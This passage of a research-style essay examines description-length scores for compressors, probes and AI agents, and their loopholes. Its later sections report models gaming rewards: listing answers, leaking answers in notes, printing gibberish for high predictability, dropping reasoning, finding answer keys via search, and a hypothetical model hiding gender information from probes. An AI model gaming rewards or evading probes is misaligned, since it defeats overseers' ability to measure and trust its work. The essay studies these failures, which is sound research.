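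Anyone who can choose the language after seeing the data can make every score meaningless. For example, they could define a language in which the single bit 0 prints the entire test set and a 1 is followed by an ordinary Python program. This language is general-purpose, satisfies the invariance theorem, and makes any other program only one bit longer than in Python. Choosing a language from a fixed list would hide only a few bits, as in Goldman's challenge. The KoLMogorov Test lets entrants invent languages and codes for their programs, so the size of the interpreter has to count towards the score.

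Even without cheating, how the programs are encoded can change the result. The same programs from the smaller SeqCoder model took up 5.26 times as much space as the synthetic data when stored as plain text, and 0.59 times as much when gzipped, which is no better than gzip on the data itself. They beat gzip only under an encoding made for the small language, which gives every function equal probability and then adds the bits for its arguments.

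Ozelim and Zenil's reference machine shows how a bias can enter unnoticed. The machine has five instructions and works on a tape that is all zeros except for the input, so zeros take little code to print. When it ran short programs, the first output bit was a 1 with a probability of only 0.278, although the machine's purpose gives no reason to favour 0. Ozelim and Zenil corrected this by giving each sequence the same probability as the sequence with its 0s and 1s swapped.

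*CodeGolf Bench* (Padwal, 2026) ranks a model's programs only against human solutions in the same language, which avoids comparing languages. The tasks come from code golf, in which programmers solve a problem in as few characters as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, averaged the 74th percentile in C++ and the 68th in Python, counting its best attempt at each problem. The main measure is length in characters, which leaves another loophole. A Unicode character can be any of about 1.1 million, so it can carry about 20 bits, and a program could pack 128 bytes of data into 51 characters. Padwal also records length in bytes, which closes the loophole.

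### Limits on running time

A program without a time limit can be short because it does an enormous amount of work. Kolmogorov complexity allows this, but a grader has to stop waiting at some point, and no general method can tell a slow program from one that will never finish. The KoLMogorov Test allows five seconds. With a time limit T, a sound score has the form

|p| + |a|, where U(p, a, y) = x within T steps

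Here p is the program, a is anything the entrant adds, such as a decoder, and x is the exact data. The language U, the free library y and the limit T must be fixed before anyone sees the data, and the program must run offline so that it can't read anything else. The lowest possible score is the time-bounded complexity of x given y. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* writes the version without a library as K^t(x) and describes it as the ideal compressed length when decoding time is limited.

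Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this quantity is computable. One can run every program no longer than the one that simply contains the data and prints it, stop each after T steps, and keep the shortest one that prints the data. For 1,024 bits of data there are far too many programs to try, but Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on their small machine, for at most 1,024 steps each. Raising T can lower the result but never increase it. With a large enough T, the result equals the Kolmogorov complexity, but there is no general way to know when T is large enough.

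The limit on computing resources can decide which method wins. Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, compressed enwik9 to 105.39 MB, including the decoder and a small set of starting weights, which is about 5% below the Hutter Prize record. Like NNCP, the program trains its 163-million-weight network again during decompression instead of storing the final weights. According to Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, compressing or decompressing the file takes two Nvidia B200 graphics processors about a week, which exceeds the Hutter Prize limit of about two days on one processor core.

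Leonid Levin proposed charging for time instead of cutting it off. His measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time t(p) to its length:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that print x of (|p| + log2 t(p))

Levin's measure adds one bit to a program's length for each doubling of its running time, a penalty that, by Hutter's calculation, would barely discourage slow programs. Suppose a 500-bit program prints the data in one second and a 300-bit program takes a minute, on a computer that runs a billion steps per second. Their totals are about 530 and 336 bits, so the slow program scores better under Levin's measure, though a five-second limit would exclude it.

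The logarithm comes from the time needed to find a program by trying them all. Levin's universal search runs all programs in turns and gives a program p of length |p| a share of about 2^(-|p|) of the total time. It therefore finishes running p after about 2^(|p|) × t(p) steps, the base-2 logarithm of which is |p| + log2 t(p). At a billion steps per second, the search finds a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps in about a second. A 40-bit program with the same running time takes 13 days, and a 100-bit one takes over 10^16 years. A language model can help by guessing a likely program without trying all the shorter ones first.

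Counting running time also weakens the invariance theorem, because an interpreter makes programs slower as well as longer. If it makes them 100 times slower, Levin's measure rises by the interpreter's length plus 6.6 bits. The effect can be much larger under a fixed time limit. A program that takes a tenth of a second in its own language would take ten seconds through the interpreter and fail a five-second test. A time limit therefore has to specify the hardware and the interpreter as well as the number of seconds.

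Hernández-Orallo uses a version of Levin's measure to rate the difficulty of sequence puzzles, with a language model in place of the programming language. In one puzzle, the terms H, H, L, B, B, C are the first letters of the chemical symbols of the elements, in order. Each hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence is scored by its log-loss plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes, and the puzzle's difficulty is the lowest such score. A hint with low log-loss can refer to everyday knowledge that a program for a minimal machine would have to spell out. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that when a language model sets the code lengths, its tokeniser and formatting rules also have to stay fixed, because they are part of the reference machine.

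Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, tried to continue the sequences, and they succeeded less often as the measured difficulty rose. But the scale depended on the reference model, so a difficulty in bits means little unless that model is named. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated success rate fell to two thirds at 129 bits when the reference was Qwen3-14B, and at 194 bits when it was the smaller Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B generally needed longer hints, and even with hints it could solve only 32 puzzles, compared with 51 for Qwen3-14B.

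## Probes that score a representation by how cheaply labels can be learned

Researchers can't read a neural network's internal numbers the way they can read a short program to see which pattern it uses, so they train a probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from those numbers. If the probe is usually right, the network may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to recognise them itself from its thousands of labelled examples.

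### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. If "dog" was assigned "verb", every "dog" in the text counted as a verb. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise each word's label.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into 1,024 numbers. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units predicted the real part of speech for 97.3% of words and the randomly assigned one for 92.8%. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for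 the linear one, so the larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

Selectivity can also rank two layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

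A representation identifies the word, and a probe that can easily identify a word can also memorise its random label. This contradicts the control's assumption that the representation contains nothing useful for predicting random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

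### Sending the labels in blocks

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with code length, the number of bits Alice needs to send the labels to Bob, who already has the representations. She uses a prequential code, sending the labels in blocks because retraining the probe after every label would take too long.

Suppose there are K possible labels and S blocks, and block i ends at label t_i. Alice sends the first block without a model, at log2 K bits per label. She encodes each later block, i + 1, with the probabilities p_i of a probe trained on the first t_i labels. The total is

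L = t_1 × log2 K - (sum over i from 1 to S-1 of log2 p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1), given their representations))

In a small invented example, a text of 16 words uses two nouns and two verbs, four times each. The first block contains one noun and one verb, the second contains the other noun and verb, and the later blocks contain all four words equally often. One representation of each word is a single number, 0 for a noun and 1 for a verb. The other identifies only which of the four words it is. For each value of the representation, the probe counts the labels seen so far and applies Laplace's rule to the counts.

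| Block | Labels | Bits, noun-or-verb number | Bits, word identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.10 | 3.32 |
| Total | 16 | 6.93 | 9.66 |

In the last two blocks, both probes would guess every label correctly, so their accuracy is the same. The second code is longer because its probe has to learn the label of each word separately. With the first representation, learning the label of one noun helps the probe predict the label of the other.

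### Where accuracy failed

Voita and Titov repeated the control task with about 950,000 words of newspaper text, 45 labels and a probe with two hidden layers. ELMo's layer 0 gives a word the same numbers in every sentence, while the numbers from layers 1 and 2 also depend on the rest of the sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Thousands of bits, real labels | Thousands of bits, random labels |
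|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. This is possible because a random label depends only on the word, whereas the real label of a word like "love" depends on the sentence, which layer 0 ignores. The code was still shorter for the real labels on every layer. Ranking layers 1 and 2 by code length also gave the same order in all five training runs, while their order by accuracy changed with the random seed.

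The separation is partly guaranteed, however, because random labels contain more information. If 40,000 different words each get a random label containing 4 bits of information, no representation fixed before the labels are drawn can bring the average code length below 160,000 bits. A long code for the random labels therefore doesn't by itself show that ELMo represents grammar.

In another test, Voita and Titov avoided this problem by keeping the labels the same and replacing the network's weights above layer 0 with random ones. A larger collection of part-of-speech labels took 192,000 bits with the trained layer 1 (97.8% accuracy), 294,000 with the random layer 1 (95.7%) and 462,000 with layer 0 alone (91.3%). Even random layers help, because they mix in information from neighbouring words, but training helped considerably more.

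Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which counts the information in the probe's weights directly, as Blier and Ollivier did for image classifiers. The results were similar. On layer 1, the code took 85,000 bits for the real labels and 470,000 for the random ones. This method removes units the probe doesn't need. On layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real labels, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. The prequential code is easier to use because it works with an ordinary probe. The two codes sometimes rank layers differently. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter with the random layer 2 than with the trained one, while the prequential code was shorter with the trained one.

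### What else changes the score

The choice of blocks affects the total even if the representation and the probe stay the same. In the 16-word example, larger blocks lengthen both codes and narrow the gap between them.

| When Alice and Bob retrain the probe | Bits, noun-or-verb number | Bits, word identity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every label | 6.34 | 9.29 | 2.95 |
| After 2, 4 and 8 labels | 6.93 | 9.66 | 2.73 |
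| After 8 labels only | 10.10 | 11.32 | 1.22 |

Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data. It took about 5,200 bits for every representation, however good.

The size of the probe matters too. Voita and Titov tried ten probes on layer 0. With eight of them, accuracy was higher for the random labels than for the real ones, but the real labels always had the shorter code. The real labels took 163,000 to 173,000 bits and the random ones took 275,000 to 438,000, so the size of the difference depended heavily on the probe. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) avoids choosing one probe by combining several in a single code that can switch between them as data accumulate. The code includes the bits needed for the switching.

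The training method also affects the score. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high learning rate may give a better final model but a longer code, because the early predictions are worse. The order of the examples also affects the score, so a fair comparison uses the same order for every representation or averages over several orders.

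Labels can also reach Bob, the receiver, without being counted. Voita and Titov decided when to stop training by checking the probe on a separate development set of 40,117 labelled words. Bob would need those labels to train the same probe, and sending them without a model would take about 220,000 bits, more than twice the total for layer 1. Every layer used the same development set, so leaving these labels out of the totals probably doesn't change the ranking of the layers, but it does understate the message lengths. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, avoid this by setting aside a tenth of the labels already sent and using those to choose settings. Bob has these labels too, so he can make the same choice.

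### Paying for the choice of settings

Picking the best of 1,024 probe settings or random seeds adds 10 bits to the code. For example, suppose the labels are ten coin tosses, which have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences. If each of 1,024 probe settings predicts a different sequence with complete certainty, one setting will match the tosses and have zero log-loss. But the receiver needs to know which setting to use, and sending that choice takes log2 1,024 = 10 bits, the same as sending the tosses themselves.

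Perez and colleagues include the choice of model in the code length. They train M kinds of model, encode each block with whichever gives the shortest code, and add log2 M bits for every block after the first. With ten models and nine blocks, this adds 8 × 3.32, or about 27 bits. Choosing among 1,024 settings in the same way would add 80 bits.

These amounts are negligible next to Voita and Titov's 96,000 bits, but they can change the result of a comparison on 50 labels. They also apply only to settings on a list fixed in advance. A researcher who writes a new probe after studying the labels has to count the length of the probe's program, just as the Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompressor.

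### Rankings that change with more data

Which representation scores best can depend on the number of labeled examples. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) compared three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, one from a network trained on photographs, and one from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and restore them. With 60 images, the autoencoder had the shortest code, at 94 nats against 123 for the photograph network. With 31,936 images, the photograph network needed 2,165 nats and the autoencoder 4,898. The ranking of ELMo's layers also changed with the amount of data. Layer 0 had the shortest code for 461 words, and layer 1 had the shortest for 474,838.

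Whitney and colleagues explain the effect with a constructed case. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and its label shows whether a secret selection of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time, and the other is the input itself. With the copy, each label takes 0.47 bits to encode, however many labels there are. With the input, a probe that solves systems of equations needs about one bit for each of the first 100 or so labels, then works out the secret selection and predicts the rest perfectly. Encoding 50 labels therefore takes about 23 bits with the copy and 50 with the input, but encoding 1,000 labels takes about 469 bits with the copy and 100 with the input.

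Their alternative is to fix how good the predictor must become, instead of how many labels to send. A user chooses a tolerable loss, ε. The ε sample complexity is the number of examples a probe needs to reach that loss. The surplus description length adds up the excess loss along the way:

surplus = sum over n of max(0, loss after n examples - ε)

Once the probe has reached ε, more data doesn't change either measure. With ε at 0.1 nats, the photograph network reached the target after 3,395 images, with a surplus of 261. The autoencoder hadn't reached it after 31,936 images. Whitney and colleagues could therefore report only a lower bound of 1,705 on its surplus, which is more useful than a definite ranking based on too little data.

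But the choice of ε can also determine which representation scores better. In the constructed case, with ε at 0.1 bits, the noisy copy never reaches the target, and the input has a surplus of about 90 bits. With ε at 0.5 bits, the copy meets the target almost at once, while the input still has a surplus of about 50 bits. Whitney and colleagues regard this dependence on ε as an advantage because the user has to state the choice openly. They acknowledge that both measures still depend on the probe.

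### Whether a representation can add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned probing as a whole. They relied on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on data can increase the information the data contain about something else. A language model such as BERT computes its representation from the sentence, so the representation can't contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. It almost certainly contains no less, because the model practically never gives two different sentences identical numbers, so one could in principle recover the sentence from its representation. The sentence and the representation therefore contain the same amount of information about parts of speech, whatever the model has learned.

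Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the best probe they can find, because a weak probe only underestimates the information in the representation. They see no difference between extracting a property and learning the task. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language.

An experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows that probe results depend on more than how much information a representation contains. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same numbers in every sentence, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, it was 0.36 with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. By the theorem, BERT can't contain less information than fastText, since its numbers also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such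 results to limited training data, which means the results reflect how easily the probes could learn from each representation.

Many researchers reply that they wanted to measure ease of extraction all along. Mahoney's encrypted zeros, for example, keep all their original information, but someone who can't decrypt them can't use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this idea precise by measuring information relative to a limited family of predictors. By that definition, computation such as decryption can "create usable information". Pimentel and colleagues accept that a good representation may make information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of ease.

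Code length measures how easily labels can be learned from a representation, relative to a given probe, training method and amount of data. This is a persuasive defense of such probes, but it also means that no probe can show how much a representation "contains" in an absolute sense.

### Testing whether a capability helps

Perez and colleagues use the same calculation to study data. To test whether a capability helps with a task, they give its output to both Alice and Bob and check whether the labels take fewer bits. For the question "Are there more cubes than spheres?" about a picture, adding the answers to "How many cubes are there?" and "How many spheres are there?" shortened the code, as expected.

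Perez and colleagues then applied the test to HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Researchers had disagreed about whether splitting these questions into simpler ones helps. Perez and colleagues found that splitting shortens the code, but mainly when the model has seen a moderate amount of data. Models trained on all the examples do almost as well without it, which partly explains why earlier studies that measured only final performance found little benefit. The influence of early examples on code length, which Whitney and colleagues criticise, is useful here because it reveals a benefit that mostly disappears with more data.

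In another test, they shuffled the words of sentence pairs from MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With the words shuffled, the labels took about 75% as many bits as they would without a model, compared with 50% when the words were in order. Earlier studies had concluded that models hardly use word order, but they had shuffled the text only after training.

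The added output is side information, so it must not contain the label. In one of the paper's results, written explanations greatly shortened the code for a similar task, but the people who wrote them already knew the answers. An explanation such as "Being in a crowd means not alone" nearly reveals that the sentences contradict each other, so part of the reduction may come from the leaked label.

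### Recent uses on language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used code-length probes on many kinds of model. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) measured how well models that inflect words encode features of speech sounds, and *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combined a prequential code with a control task to study a time-series forecasting model. The older accuracy-based controls remain in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to the right answer when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and the real probes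 clearly outperformed them.

Donoway and colleagues apply the idea to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a particular task. They want to distinguish teaching a model something new from bringing out an ability it already has. Their measure, excess description length, subtracts what the final model would need for the same number of new labels:

excess = prequential code length - (number of labels × final loss on new data)

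In the example with 16 words, the final probe gives each correct label a probability of 9/10 under the first representation, so 16 new labels would take 2.43 bits to encode. The excess is 6.93 - 2.43 = 4.50 bits, which is what the probe has learned about labels in general. For random labels the expected excess is zero, because memorising them doesn't help the probe predict new ones. The measure needs no value for ε, but it still depends on the training method. The paper supports it with proofs and simplified models, not experiments on real language models.

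### Training a model against the probe

The discussion so far has assumed that the representation is fixed before it is measured. If a developer trains a model to improve the probe's score, the model can change the representation to suit the probe. The code length includes the labels and the effort of learning them, but not the representation itself.

A model rewarded for a short code could reserve one number in its representation for each part of speech and set the right one to 1. On Voita and Titov's data, this might reduce the total from 96,000 bits towards the 5,200 bits of the first block. If the model sets these numbers correctly for new sentences, it has learned to identify parts of speech, though it may not use them for anything else. The score is worthless if the model has memorised the labels of the test sentences, which testing on newly labelled text would reveal.

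Rewarding a long code, as a developer might do to remove information about gender, is riskier. The model could store two bits that are equal for one gender and different for the other, where each bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either gender. A linear probe then learns nothing and needs a full bit to encode each label, as if the information were gone. But a probe with a small hidden layer can learn the rule from a few examples, and so can the model's own later layers. If the model spread the information over 100 bits, as in the secret selection of Whitney and colleagues, most larger probes would probably fail too.

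None of these studies trained a model against a code-length probe, so it is unknown whether training would find such an encoding. The closest evidence comes from *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), which found that methods meant to stop models from relying on misleading patterns made those patterns easier to extract from the representations.

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) measured how many bits it takes to encode the gender of people described in short biographies. With the final layer of the original BERT-base, the code was 23.47 times shorter than one without a model. Further training meant to reduce bias slightly improved the model's results on all three benchmarks of biased output, but it also raised this compression ratio to 24.63. The most effective method retrained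 the larger BERT on text with neutral words in place of gendered ones, which lowered its ratio from 23.08 to 11.98. Even then, a label took only about 0.08 bits, so gender remained easy to predict.

These models improved on one measure, but a second measure that was not used in training showed that the information was still there. If developers use the probe itself as the training target, they need a different check. They can test the finished model with kinds of probe that were not used in training, and change the suspected information inside the model to see whether its answers change.

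## Scoring agents that share tools and rebuild only the meaning

A code-length probe gives the receiver one uncounted aid, the model's representation. An AI agent has many more aids, because it combines a language model with tools such as search engines, databases and programs that check its work. In June 2026 Qin and Zhang proposed scoring such a system as a whole, by the number of bits a receiver needs if it has the same model, tools and budget. In some of their tasks, the receiver only has to produce something that a judge accepts as equivalent to the original data.

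### Code length for a whole system

The sender and the receiver each run a program that can call language models and tools within a budget, such as a maximum number of model calls. The sender's budget may be larger. Both know some public information c, for example a question. The sender reads the item x, for example the answer, and writes a message m. From m and c, the receiver produces y. The attempt succeeds if y agrees with x on every property in a list fixed beforehand. The agentic code length of x is then

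L(x | c) = the number of bits in m

If the properties include every byte, this is an ordinary code length with the models, tools and c as side information.

The value of a component is the average code length without it minus the average with it. This measure can show progress that a success rate misses. A tool that raises the probability of the right output from 2^(-100) to 2^(-10) leaves the success rate near zero but saves 90 bits. The value also depends on what the system already has. If two search engines find the same page, the second one added saves no bits.

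When many outputs would be acceptable, the sender can use seed coding. A language model gives the same output whenever it runs with the same random seed. The sender tries N seeds, finds one whose output the judge accepts, and sends that seed's index, which takes log2 N bits, rounded up. The sender adds one bit to mark whether the message is a seed or, if no seed worked, an arithmetic code for the exact item. If one output in 1,000 is acceptable, the sender needs about 1,000 tries and an index of about 10 bits. Finding one particular text with a log-loss of 445 bits would take about 2^445 tries.

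The receiver has to replay the sender's run exactly, but a live search engine may return different pages the second time. Qin and Zhang suggest treating such outside inputs as if a long shared seed had generated them. That would give the receiver the pages' contents, including any answers on them, without counting them toward the message's length.

### What the tools saved

| Task | Component | Without it | With it |
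|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Wikipedia text | Function that reverses each line | 2.877 bits per byte | 0.742 |
| Chess games | List of legal moves | 9.828 bits per move | 6.545 |
| Hidden parts of proteins | Similar known proteins | 200.65 bits per protein | 116.80 |
| Any protein of the right family | Feedback from a checker | 402.99 bits per protein | 27.58 |
| Answers to questions | Relevant documents | 24.46 bits per answer | 6.17 |

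In the text task, a small language model predicted a megabyte of Wikipedia badly when each line was reversed. With the tool, the sender restores the lines before encoding them, and the receiver reverses them again after decoding. A function that reverses lines fits in about 100 bytes, so counting it would add less than 0.001 bits per byte and leave the saving almost unchanged. The score of 0.742 bits per byte excludes the model's 360 million weights, so it isn't comparable with the Hutter Prize record of 0.886.

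In the chess task, the tool lists the legal moves, and the program rescales the model's probabilities for those moves to sum to 1. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, and identifying one of 35 equally likely moves takes 5.1 bits. Treating all legal moves as equally likely, without using the language model, would therefore almost certainly take fewer bits than the system's 6.545. The tool's value of 3.283 bits partly reflects how badly this model plays chess.

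In the first protein task, the receiver already had about 70% of each sequence, and a protein model predicted the rest. Mixing a similar known protein into the prediction with a fixed weight lowered the average code length to 143.83 bits. Estimating the weight from the part of the sequence the receiver already had, which the receiver can also do, lowered the average to 116.80 bits. For 24 of the 100 sequences, the code was still longer than without the known protein.

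In the other protein task, any sequence that a checker assigned to the right family was acceptable. Without feedback, the sender found one within 32 tries for 68% of the proteins. When the program could read which required patterns were missing and repair them, the success rate rose to 98%. A success takes about six bits, so almost all of the 402.99-bit average without feedback comes from the failures, which must have taken roughly 1,250 bits each to spell out. The feedback's value of 375 bits comes mostly from not having to spell out 30 more proteins in every 100. A better code for the failures would reduce this value even if the feedback stayed the same.

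The question task used 100 questions from HotpotQA, each with two relevant passages and eight irrelevant ones. Qin and Zhang gave the model the two passages that the dataset marks as relevant instead of running a search engine, so 6.17 bits is the score with a perfect retriever. If the receiver had all ten passages, telling it which two to read would take another 5.5 bits, for a total of 11.7. When the model read all ten, the code took only 7.34 bits and no such hint was needed. Two irrelevant passages saved 2.95 bits on average, though they made the code longer for 24 of the questions.

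### A tool that contains the answer

Suppose the tool in the text task stores the test file and prints it instead of reversing lines. The code length falls to zero, and the tool's value is 2.877 bits per byte, compared with 2.135 for the line-reversing tool. Counting the tool's size, as the Hutter Prize does for decompressors, would expose this.

Web search can have the same effect without anyone intending it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that answer medical exam questions by searching the web. On one older benchmark, an agent called Tongyi Deep Research found pages containing both the question and its answer for almost a quarter of the questions. It answered 97.5% of one group of these questions correctly, compared with 84.4% when its searches found suspicious sites but neither the question nor the answer.

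Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure appears to come from 149 questions in a harder benchmark. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where it never found a suspicious site. But Wang and colleagues detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149, which could add at most two points. The rest of the gap may come from other clues or from differences in difficulty.

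A more direct test is to remove the leaks and rerun the questions. The AI company Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, after finding 11 unintended solutions on a web-search benchmark. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct on the rerun, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Code length could be more sensitive to such leaks than accuracy. If an agent gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 after honest research and 0.99 after finding an answer key, it will usually answer correctly both times, but the code length falls from 0.74 bits to 0.01 bits.

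### What the sender's search measures

Qin and Zhang used 64 short children's stories for the last task. The sender writes a summary, encodes it with a language model and adds a three-bit seed. The receiver's model writes a new story from the summary, and another model judges whether that story keeps the original's characters, conflict, main events and ending. The sender tries several summaries and sends the shortest one that leads to a story the judge accepts.

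| Summaries tried | Bits per story | Stories sent as summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292.1 | 64.1% |
| 2 | 238.9 | 84.4% |
| 4 | 202.9 | 95.3% |
| 8 | 175.3 | 100% |
| 16 | 154.1 | 100% |
| 64 | 127.5 | 100% |

An exact code takes 445.5 bits on average. With one summary per story, 36% of the stories need it, so part of the early improvement comes from fewer stories needing it. Beyond eight summaries per story, every story has an accepted summary, and further search only finds shorter ones.

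The message contains the whole summary and the seed, so the search doesn't hide any bits. But the receiver has the same model and the same eight seeds in every row. The 164.6-bit drop therefore measures how much the sender searched, and doesn't show that either side's model understands stories better. Two systems are comparable only if their senders have equal search budgets, or if researchers report the whole curve.

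More search also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of bad stories, independently each time. With one bad summary and eight seeds, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is about 8%. With 64 bad summaries and eight seeds each, it is over 99%. Because the sender keeps the shortest accepted summary, it will tend to pick one that leaves out part of the plot. Qin and Zhang acknowledge that the judge may be unreliable, but their results don't show how much of the saving comes from its errors.

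### A weaker judge gives a shorter code

Qin and Zhang also varied the judge's standard. The weakest required only the same characters, and stricter ones added the conflict, the main events and the ending. The average code length rose at each step. This had to happen, because they applied the stricter standards to the same saved stories and a stricter standard can only reject more of them, though they present it as a confirmed prediction. The experiment does show that a code length for approximate reconstruction means little without a stated standard.

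If the judge accepts everything, the message can be empty. It can also be empty with a strict judge if the receiver can run the judge. For example, if the task is to write any program that passes a public set of tests, the receiver can try seeds until one produces a program that passes. Qin and Zhang use this case to argue that the receiver's computing time must be limited.

But a time limit may not be enough, because the checker in the second protein task never compares a candidate with the original. With 32 tries and no message, a receiver could run the checker itself and find an acceptable sequence as often as the sender did. It could also copy a known member of the family that has the required patterns. The score for that task measures how easily the system produces some member of the family, and the message contains almost no information about the particular protein. The receiver can't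 run the story judge in the same way, because the judge needs the original story, which the receiver doesn't have.

He, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, judge summaries by how much information they carry about their source. They studied systems in which a small model summarises documents and a larger one answers questions from the summaries. Their measure compares a summary's probability given its own document with its average probability over N documents:

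information = average of log2 (p(summary | its document) / average p(summary | any of the N documents))

The larger model tended to make smaller prediction errors when summaries carried more information per token (correlation -0.84). This lets researchers assess the summariser separately from the model that uses its output. But with N files, the measure can't exceed log2 N bits. For 20 patient files the maximum is 4.3 bits, which a summary consisting only of the patient's name could reach. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing ordinary summarisers than as a training reward.

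### Rewards for short or predictable text

Developers train models on related rewards, and several have reported how the models exploited them. Most of these experiments use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cmprsr*, trained a small model to shorten texts before a larger, more expensive model reads them. At first, they rewarded the small model when the larger one could answer questions from the shortened text. The small model learned to list many possible answers instead of compressing the text. They then rewarded it when the larger model could reproduce a summary of the full text from the shortened version.

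The repaired model kept close to the requested length. On meeting transcripts, the kind of text it was trained on, the larger model scored 0.35 on questions when the text was cut to about 30% of its length, while an older method that only deletes words scored 0.33. On a broader collection of long documents, the larger model scored 0.19 and the older method scored 0.20. The new reward removed the incentive to list answers, but the results show little general improvement in answering questions.

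A compressor that sees the question has a stronger incentive to send the answer instead of compressing the text. In *Thinking as Compression* (2026), one model reads a long text and a question and writes notes, and another answers from the notes alone. A rule gave zero reward to notes that disclosed the answer. Without the rule, a detector flagged 71.7% of the notes for disclosure, and 61.7% of the answers were exactly right. With it, the detector flagged 0.9%, and accuracy fell to 51.8%. The detector isn't strict, since the paper's own example asks which of two films came out earlier, and the notes name the film. Sending the answer keeps the notes short but doesn't preserve the text. The notes led to better answers than the full text did. The paper attributes this to removing distractions, but the note-writing model may have solved many of the questions itself.

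*EffComp* (2026) removes another shortcut by dropping training questions that the answering model answers correctly without any text. For those questions, even an empty compression would get full marks for accuracy.

A blog post, *Poirot Confronts Goodhart*, describes a model trained to summarise logs of software agents. The reward was based on how predictable the summary was given the log, a measure that had been good at identifying bad summaries before training. The model first invented plausible details, then repeated names from the log, then printed digits, and finally printed rows of dashes and quotation marks, which earned one of the highest rewards of the run. A penalty five times as strong for departing from the model's original behaviour slowed the decline but didn't make the summaries more faithful. The post also reports tests of four other rewards, with another AI model rating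 faithfulness from 1 to 5. The untrained model scored 2.1.

| Reward | Best rating | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability of the summary given the log | 2 | 1 by step 30 |
| The lower of the predictabilities in the two directions | 2 | 1 by step 20 |
| Predictability given the log, with a penalty if the summary is too predictable without it | 4 | 1 by step 50 |
| How much the log raises the summary's predictability | 3.0 | 1.5 by step 40 |
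| Predictability of the log given the summary | 4 | 1 by step 60 |

The fourth row averages four runs, and the others are single runs on only 48 logs, so small differences mean little. The fourth reward prevented gibberish, but it kept rising while the summaries got worse. The fifth seemed to follow quality, though the model couldn't improve it steadily. The post suggests subtracting the log's own predictability from the fifth reward. Under GRPO this would change nothing, because it would lower the reward of every summary of the same log by the same amount. The post includes no test of two-part code length, which would count the summary's bits as well as the log's.

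Other developers reward models for reasoning in fewer tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) penalized length only on problems that the model solved in every attempt. Within about 385 training steps, answers became 37.5% shorter and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. But whenever training continued for too long, the model ended up giving wrong answers with no reasoning.

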